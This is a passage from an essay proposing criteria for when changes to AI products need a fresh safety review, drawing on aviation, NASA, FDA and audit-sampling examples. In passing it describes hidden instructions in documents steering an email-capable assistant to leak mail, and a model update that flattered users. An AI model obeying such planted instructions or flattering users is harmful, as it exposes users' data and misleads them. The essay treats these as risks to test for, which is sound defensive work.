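Relying on someone else's clearance is usually reasonable, and large companies could not work otherwise. Murati's account shows that a colleague can easily check a clearance by asking the person who supposedly gave it. The clearance should also cover what is being decided. Lawyers can say whether a company's rules require a review, but their answer doesn't establish whether the model is safe. Approval of one enhancement also does not extend to two others that launch alongside it.

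### "Each part is small"

A team may split a change into parts because it normally works in small steps. For instance, the makers of the document assistant could first let it read a user's inbox, then draft replies, then send them after the user confirms, and finally send them unprompted. Releasing software this way is good practice, since each step is easier to test and undo.

Splitting can still let a serious risk go unreviewed, even when the screen works correctly on every part. Suppose each of the four steps has a 0.3% chance of causing a serious unexamined harm. With the other figures from the earlier worked example, an $8,000 review of one step would save only $6,000 on average, so the company should skip it. But the chance that at least one of the four steps causes such a harm is 1 − 0.997<sup>4</sup>, or about 1.2%. Reviewing all four together would save about $24,000 on average,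 so it would be worthwhile even at $16,000, twice the cost of reviewing one step.

This calculation treats the risks as independent, so it leaves out harms that arise only when capabilities are combined, such as reading strangers' messages and sending mail without confirmation. A company can deal with either problem without reviewing every step, by planning one review of the finished product or of the step that first allows the parts to do harm together.

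Splitting can also limit what reviewers know. The international panel on the 737 MAX found that information about MCAS reached separate groups in fragments, which made the system's full effect hard to recognize. Flight controls and pilot training were handled by different FAA staff, so each group could judge its own part correctly and still miss the danger.

### How often the arguments are right

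The public cases are a biased sample. Suppose a large company decides 10,000 times a year that a change is not new, and 1% of those decisions are wrong. If outsiders notice trouble from one in ten of the mistakes, the public hears about 10 bad decisions and none of the 9,900 good ones. Many of the 2026 disputes also come from a single watchdog, which looks for violations and has little reason to publicize launches where it finds none.

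Some of the disputed AI releases turned out well by the companies' own tests, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and the new Deep Think, which both stayed below Google's critical levels. These results suggest that even contested "not new" judgments are often right about catastrophic risk. They don't prove that the earlier arguments were good, because nobody could have known the results without testing. The MCAS case turned out much worse, which is partly why it is famous.

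### Why organizations accept weak arguments

The team that wants to launch usually answers the screening questions. It knows the product best, but it also bears the cost of a delay and only a small part of any later harm. In the same worked example, suppose a team would bear the whole $8,000 cost of a review but only 5% of the $5 million loss, which the review has a 40% chance of preventing. For the team, a review pays for itself only if the chance of a serious unexamined harm is above

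8,000 ÷ (0.05 × 5,000,000 × 0.4) = 8%

The figure for the whole company is 0.4%. If the risk falls between those two figures, a team could estimate it honestly and still be better off without the review.

The burden of a review can also affect the estimate itself. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because crossing a threshold could have forced the company to slow down while competitors continued. He does not think this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. Similar pressures affected the railway companies' judgments and perhaps the generator design at San Onofre.

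Past success makes the arguments more persuasive. The best-known account of this is *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing seven astronauts, after hot gas escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber rings were supposed to seal. Engineers first saw gas damage to a ring in 1981, although the design allowed for none. They studied the damage, decided there was still a margin of safety and kept flying. When they found more damage on later flights, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted instead of with the original requirement.

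Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. In her account, NASA's staff mostly followed their own procedures, and the standard moved a little each time they did. Investigators of the 2003 loss of the shuttle Columbia found a similar pattern in how NASA had come to accept foam striking the spacecraft.

Charles Perrow, another sociologist who studied accidents, objected that a cultural explanation plays down power. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against going ahead in the cold, and their managers overruled them. One of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, had written a memo in 1985 warning of a catastrophe. The damage had evidently not come to seem normal to everyone, so giving the engineers authority to stop the launch might have helped more than better procedures.

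The label "normalized deviance" is also easier to apply after an accident than before one. Engineers sometimes learn that a requirement was stricter than necessary and sensibly relax it, which can look just like normalized deviance at the time. A run of successes isn't enough to tell the two apart. All 24 earlier shuttle missions had returned safely, but even if each mission had a nearly 12% chance of being lost, 24 safe returns in a row would happen about one time in 20. NASA needed to know, from tests, why the gas had never leaked seriously and whether that would still be true on a freezing morning.

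## What criteria would work better?

A screening procedure has to work even when a team believes its change is minor. The procedure below is this reference's proposal. No organization has tried the whole procedure, though most of its parts are in use somewhere.

1. Compare the product as it will be after the change with the last fully reviewed version, as the FDA requires for medical devices, so that small changes add up.
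2. Ask which assumptions behind that review the change would break. The answer doesn't depend on whether anyone calls the change new.
3. Hold a review if the answer to any of seven factual questions is yes. One yes is enough, because in a system that adds up points, such as GitLab's, a low answer can cancel out a high one.
4. For every other change, weigh the worst credible consequence, the uncertainty, and the company's ability to notice a problem and undo it. European railways use similar criteria, but without a fixed rule for combining them, and many companies used that freedom to avoid assessment.
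5. Run a cheap standard test on every change, because one line can alter behavior, as a length limit did in Anthropic's coding assistant.
6. Limit how much can change between reviews, and give every review an expiry date. Google's exposed API keys became dangerous although the web pages containing them stayed the same.
7. Let a change skip steps 3 and 4 if reviewers approved a plan for it in advance and it passes the plan's tests, as the FDA allows.
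8. Have someone outside the launching team decide and record the reasons, because the team bears the cost of a delay and little of any later harm. Auditors then re-examine a random sample of the decisions not to review.

A review needs to cover only the claims that the change affects, so it may take a day instead of a month. If a change casts doubt on an assumption without clearly making it false, the company repeats the test that supports the claim and holds a review only if the result is worse.

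The first two steps need a baseline, which many AI products lack. CERRE points out that general-purpose AI systems usually have no initial assessment under the AI Act to compare a change with. A company without a baseline has to do one full review first. It should then write a page stating what the product can read and do, who uses it, who checks its output, which model it runs on and which safeguards it relies on.

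### Seven questions with factual answers

People can argue for weeks about whether an email tool is significant, but they can settle in a minute whether the assistant can send email. The third step therefore asks about facts:

- Can the product send, buy, delete or change anything that it couldn't before? In OWASP's scenario, the ability to send messages is what lets an attacker steal a user's mail.
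- Can it read anything sensitive, or anything that strangers can write, that it couldn't read before? Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from an industry body, warns that wider access to tools and outside data gives attackers more ways in.
- Will a new group of people use it? The British regulator's concerns about Snapchat's chatbot centered on users aged 13 to 17.
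- Will it work for longer, or take more steps, before a person checks? OpenAI itself argued that certain safeguards mattered mainly for models that can work alone for long periods.
- Will it remember more between conversations? A hidden instruction could then outlast the document it came in.
- Does it run on a different model, including a retrained version of the same one? The April 2025 update to GPT-4o would have counted.
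- Does the change remove or weaken a safeguard? The FDA probably expects a new submission if a surgical robot's safety limit becomes looser.

The second question mentions strangers because a list limited to sensitive data would miss the case where an assistant that can already send email gains access to public web pages.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) helps reviewers judge such combinations. It names three properties an AI agent may have: it can process untrustworthy input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside world. An agent with all three in one session should not work unsupervised until developers can reliably detect and refuse hidden instructions. A change that gives an agent its third property deserves a more thorough review than one that gives it its first. Meta says the rule doesn't cover ordinary mistakes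 or excessive privileges, so it can't replace the seven questions.

### Weighing the changes that remain

Most changes will get seven noes. For these, the screener rates the worst credible consequence and the uncertainty as high or low. The change goes to review if both are high and skips it if both are low. If only one is high, the change can skip review only if the company would notice a problem quickly and could undo the harm.

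Rolling back a change doesn't necessarily undo the harm it caused. OpenAI could restore an earlier version of GPT-4o, but it couldn't take back the advice people had already read. A screener who considers only whether a change can be rolled back will overestimate how reversible many AI changes are.

The screener treats novelty as a sign of uncertainty and rates the uncertainty as high if nobody at the company has run anything similar. An unusual summary layout would rate high on uncertainty but low on consequence, so it could go ahead if the team watched for complaints. Earlier experience lowers the uncertainty only if it involved the same data, powers and users.

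As under the FDA's rules, the screener rates the consequence before counting any safeguard that the change adds.

### A standard test for every change

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends automated tests with alerts for statistically significant changes. A company could keep a set of, say, 2,000 requests and run them once on the new version and twice on the baseline, to allow for noise.

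*VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI agents in drug development, says exhaustive testing is generally infeasible and recommends a mix of typical cases, boundary cases, foreseeable misuse, and rare failures with serious consequences. For the document assistant, that mix would include ordinary contracts, very long or badly scanned ones, requests for other people's files, and documents with hidden instructions. It should also include questions that reveal whether the assistant flatters users.

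If a failure occurs once in 1,000 similar requests, a test of 2,000 requests has an 86% chance of showing it at least once (1 − 0.999<sup>2000</sup>). If it occurs once in 10,000, the chance is only 18%. Organizations should therefore review a change if the test result is bad, but they should never use a good result to skip a review that the earlier steps required.

### When a review expires

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) measured how long an audit of a supplier's model stays accurate. Models decided whether and how much to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university. The experiment ran in September 2025 and again in September and October 2026, with 248,400 calls to the models in total. Founders from elite universities received more money in every run, so the bias persisted.

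Audit measurements can go out of date quickly. Suppliers have since retired two of the four models audited in 2025 and withdrawn a third from the access route that the audit used. The fourth still had the same name a year later, but its preference for elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of what it was. New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year, so an audit could be out of date for months while still counting as evidence.

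Facchini concludes that a change to the model, rather than a fixed schedule, should trigger a new audit. That works only if the customer learns of the change. Suppliers promised between zero and six months' notice, and failed to give the promised notice in both cases the study could check. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models. None published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model it served was the one in its safety evaluation. The model name deepseek-chat stayed the same through ten documented releases in 19 months.

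A company that uses a supplier's model therefore needs an expiry date for each risk review, as well as triggers for a new one. A reasonable starting point is 12 months for a product that only produces text and six months for one that can take actions, with the standard test run weekly in between, even when nobody has announced a change. A serious incident or a newly discovered kind of attack should invalidate the review immediately.

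The limit on cumulative change is harder to set. Using the figures from the cost rule, an $8,000 review pays for itself once the combined chance of a serious unexamined harm exceeds 0.4%. If each cleared change carries a one in 2,000 chance, the total passes 0.4% at the ninth change. If the chance is one in 50,000, it takes about 200 changes. Companies don't know their own chance per change at first, so they should begin with a low limit, perhaps ten cleared changes, and raise it only as evidence accumulates.

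### Who decides, and how to check the decisions

Security engineers from other teams could take turns making the decision. A committee isn't necessary, and surveys of software firms found no sign that approval by a general board reduced failures. The record can be short, but it should include the baseline, answers to the seven questions, the reason for the decision and who made it. FedRAMP requires the name and title of the approver in every notice of a significant change. Changes to the screening rules need a record too. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of AI companies' safety frameworks, found that when risk reports every three to six months replaced a trigger based on a fourfold rise in effective compute, the announcement included the new schedule but not the removal of the old trigger.

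Recorded decisions also make an audit possible. Every quarter, auditors draw 60 decisions at random from all those that ended in "no review" and examine each change properly. Suppose they find no missed change. If 5% of all such decisions were wrong, the chance of drawing 60 good ones would be

0.95<sup>60</sup> = 0.046

or less than one in 20. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that its missed-change rate is below about 5%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, give surgeons a shortcut for the same calculation: after *n* operations without a particular complication, its true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*. If the auditors find one missed change among the 60, the upper limit rises to just under 8%.

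The calculation assumes that auditors recognize every missed change they see. If they recognize only half, the limit doubles to about 10%. A company can measure how many they recognize by mixing some invented bad decisions in with the real ones they audit. If the auditors spot 16 of 20, they recognize about 80%, and the limit becomes 5% ÷ 0.8, or roughly 6%.

Auditing 60 decisions is a good way to detect a screen that is often wrong, but finding no errors is much weaker evidence that the screen is good. If 10% of the decisions were wrong, the auditors would almost certainly draw at least one of them. If 1% were wrong, they would draw one less than half the time. Lowering the upper limit on the error rate to the break-even rate of 0.4% would take about three years of samples with no errors. The products and the screeners would also have to stay much the same throughout, which is unlikely in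 AI.

Few AI laboratories promise anything similar. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against practices from other high-risk industries. Seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. The scores cover only what the companies put in writing, so some may do more in practice.

### Three decisions about the document assistant

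The email tool is easy to decide on because it breaks two assumptions in the assistant's safety case and the answer to the first of the seven questions is yes. The screener sends it for a review limited to leaks and hidden instructions, and asks the team to repeat the accuracy test.

The reviewers find that the assistant would have all three properties that Meta lists. Meta's guidance for a similar agent allows email only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. The reviewers let the assistant write to the user's own address immediately. It may write to other people only after the user has seen the full text and the recipient, and it may not send anything unprompted. Users may approve drafts without reading them, a danger Meta also mentions, so the team first runs a trial in which some drafts have the wrong recipient. If most of the volunteers miss the error, email to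 other people stays off. The approved version becomes the new baseline.

A month later, the team wants to add a line to the system prompt asking for bullet points instead of paragraphs. The answer to all seven questions is no. The edit casts some doubt on the claim that summaries are accurate, because lawyers tested the old prompt. The standard test can check this claim, since it includes 500 documents in which the lawyers marked the important clauses. Each version omits a clause in five summaries. On the 2,000 general requests, 27 outcomes differ from the baseline, compared with 24 between two runs of the baseline itself. The worst credible consequence is a summary that is harder to read, and the team can restore the old prompt in minutes. The screener decides against a review, records the decision in three sentences and counts the edit toward the limit on cumulative change.

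If the new line had instead limited summaries to 100 words, the decision might have been different. The edit would have been just as small, but the test could well have shown more missing clauses.

The supplier then announces that it will retire the model. A replacement normally requires a review, but the reviewers approved a plan for it when they examined the email tool. Under the plan, a new model can replace the old one if it omits a clause in at most five of the 500 summaries, obeys hidden instructions no more often than the old one, and changes its behavior only in ways the plan mentions. The new model omits a clause in three summaries and obeys one hidden instruction in 200 documents, compared with four for the old model. But it tells users whether to sign the contract in 30 of the 500 summaries, up from two with the old model.

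The new model is better on average, but the plan doesn't cover legal advice, so the swap goes to reviewers, who consider only that question. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which deals with robots, similarly advises against releasing an update just because its average scores have improved. The reviewers ask the team to instruct the model not to give legal advice. The team repeats the tests, and the number of responses containing such advice falls to one. If the first tests had produced no legal advice, the team could have switched models without a review.

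The results in these examples are invented, but they show the range of possible answers: a review with conditions, no review, and a short review of a single question.

### How other proposals draw the line

Proposals published in 2025 and 2026 differ mainly in how much they require after a small change. At the strict end, *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) would require any modified AI system to be approved again before it returned to operation. *Recursive Governance* (2026) would suspend an AI agent as soon as its supplier released a new model version and reinstate it only after fresh validation, with no waivers for agents in Tiers 1 and 2. Under such rules, no one could avoid review by arguing that a change is minor. But the rules would also stop a product over a bullet-point edit or a supplier's routine update, so companies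 would soon look for exceptions.

In other proposals, the response depends on the kind of change. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* calls for an impact analysis of every safety-relevant change, followed by targeted tests for minor ones and possibly a new evaluation for changes to a robot's physical authority or core behavior. Under Abraham and Bucknall's proposal, a large shift in capability or in refusals, or a new dangerous capability, would require a full re-evaluation. A measurable drift in behavior would require updated documents, and a change to a component, such as a system prompt, filter or tool, would require disclosure within a fixed time. They offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations.

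Under that scheme, the email tool would probably need only disclosure, because it changes a component but not the model's test scores. Disclosure would help outsiders, which is the scheme's main purpose, but it wouldn't make anyone look for the leak before launch. The procedure proposed here therefore requires a review whenever a feature adds a new power to act, whatever the tests show.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes that the EU extend its threshold for modified models, which is now based on computing power, to cover changes in a whole system's behavior. It also suggests that monitoring should lead to periodic reassessment instead of full recertification, which would suit systems that keep learning after release.

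Several proposals count events outside the product as reasons for a new review. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) calls for reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes and after the discovery of possible new risks. For AI in criminal justice, the Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix H* (2026) lists unexpected behavior, evidence of bias and changes in the law. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* includes new information about threats as a reason, and recommends that a safety case state the model version, setting and capability level beyond which it no longer holds. DeepMind's case covered "immediate successors" within four months. The reviewers considered this limit informal because nothing measurable defined it.

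*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) is the closest match to the eight steps. It proposes examining slow-moving matters, such as a company's governance, once or twice a year, holding reviews after events such as releases, and monitoring fast-changing behavior automatically. A certificate would lose status when a material change undermined its assumptions. But the paper acknowledges there is no consensus yet on what should trigger recertification. The seven questions are one attempt to define those triggers for everyday products.

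### Delay, fatigue and gaming

Any review can delay something useful. FedRAMP stopped requiring advance permission for significant changes partly so that agencies could get new capabilities "without undue delay", though it still expects strict change management. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes a year and the eight steps select 80 for review at $8,000 each. Those reviews would cost $640,000, compared with $8 million for reviewing everything, and the other 920 changes would wait only for an automated test and a short decision. Emergencies need a separate process. FedRAMP lets providers make urgent changes first and complete the notices and assessment afterward. That approach would have suited OpenAI when it edited GPT-4o's system prompt late on a Sunday night.

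Too many reviews can also make each one less effective. If tired reviewers prevent a harm 10% of the time instead of 40%, the break-even chance in the cost rule rises from 0.4% to 1.6%, and many of their reviews are no longer worth the cost. A company should track how often each of the seven questions leads to a finding. If a question hasn't led to one, narrowing its reviews is safer than dropping them, because even after 50 reviews without a finding the true rate could still be 6%.

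People will learn to game any list. They may describe a new power as an old one, split a change into parts or tune a product to the standard test. Software can fill in some of the seven answers directly from the product's permissions and model settings, which removes the temptation to misdescribe a new power. Comparing each change with the last reviewed version makes splitting pointless. Tuning is harder to stop. Abraham and Bucknall expect companies to optimize for known tests while behavior drifts in areas the tests don't cover. They think that rotating the questions or keeping some secret would reduce the problem but not end it. A team could also propose a vague change plan, so reviewers should refuse any plan without a pass mark.

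The most serious objection is that no list names every risk, and even a full review can miss a harm it has no test for, as happened with GPT-4o's flattery. Most of the companies that Stelling and colleagues examined scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. It would help if each review reserved some time for testers to explore without a script. Anyone who works on the product should also be able to send a change to review without proof if something seems wrong to them, as it did to OpenAI's testers.

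### Small firms

A company with five employees can't staff an independent audit, but it can keep a one-page baseline, answer seven questions and ask someone who didn't build the feature to check the answers, perhaps an adviser or a counterpart at another firm. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) describes a lightweight version of the standard test, in which software checks that an agent still meets a short list of minimum conditions, both on a schedule and after changes to models, sources or permissions. These checks are meant to catch operational failures, so a small firm would have to add its own tests for leaks and bad advice.

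Small firms may also need fewer reviews. FedRAMP expects that a small cloud service may go years without making a change in FedRAMP's most serious category. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also simplifies documentation duties for smaller companies. But a small firm that handles medical records can do as much harm to each patient as a large one, so the depth of a review should depend on the possible harm, not the number of employees.

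The audit's main weakness is its small sample. If a firm audits ten decisions and finds no missed changes, its missed-change rate could still be as high as about 26%. Six similar firms could reach the 5% limit by pooling ten such decisions each, but the result would be an average and could hide one careless firm.

### What nobody has tested

The evidence for most of these steps comes from other industries or from single incidents. Medical device companies use fixed baselines and change plans, but few published results show whether those rules prevent harm, and a device has a much narrower purpose than an AI assistant. The railway criteria have a poor record when companies apply them alone, and nobody has tried the stricter rule for combining them. Automated tests are already common for AI products, but they measure skill better than they detect rare harms.

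The seven questions, the expiry dates and the limit of ten cleared changes are judgment calls, and others could reasonably choose differently. The audit calculation also depends on how well auditors recognize a missed change in an AI product, which is unknown.

A company could test the procedure by running it alongside its existing one for three months without letting it block anything. Reviewers would then examine every change for which the two procedures gave different results, and a random sample of the changes that both cleared.
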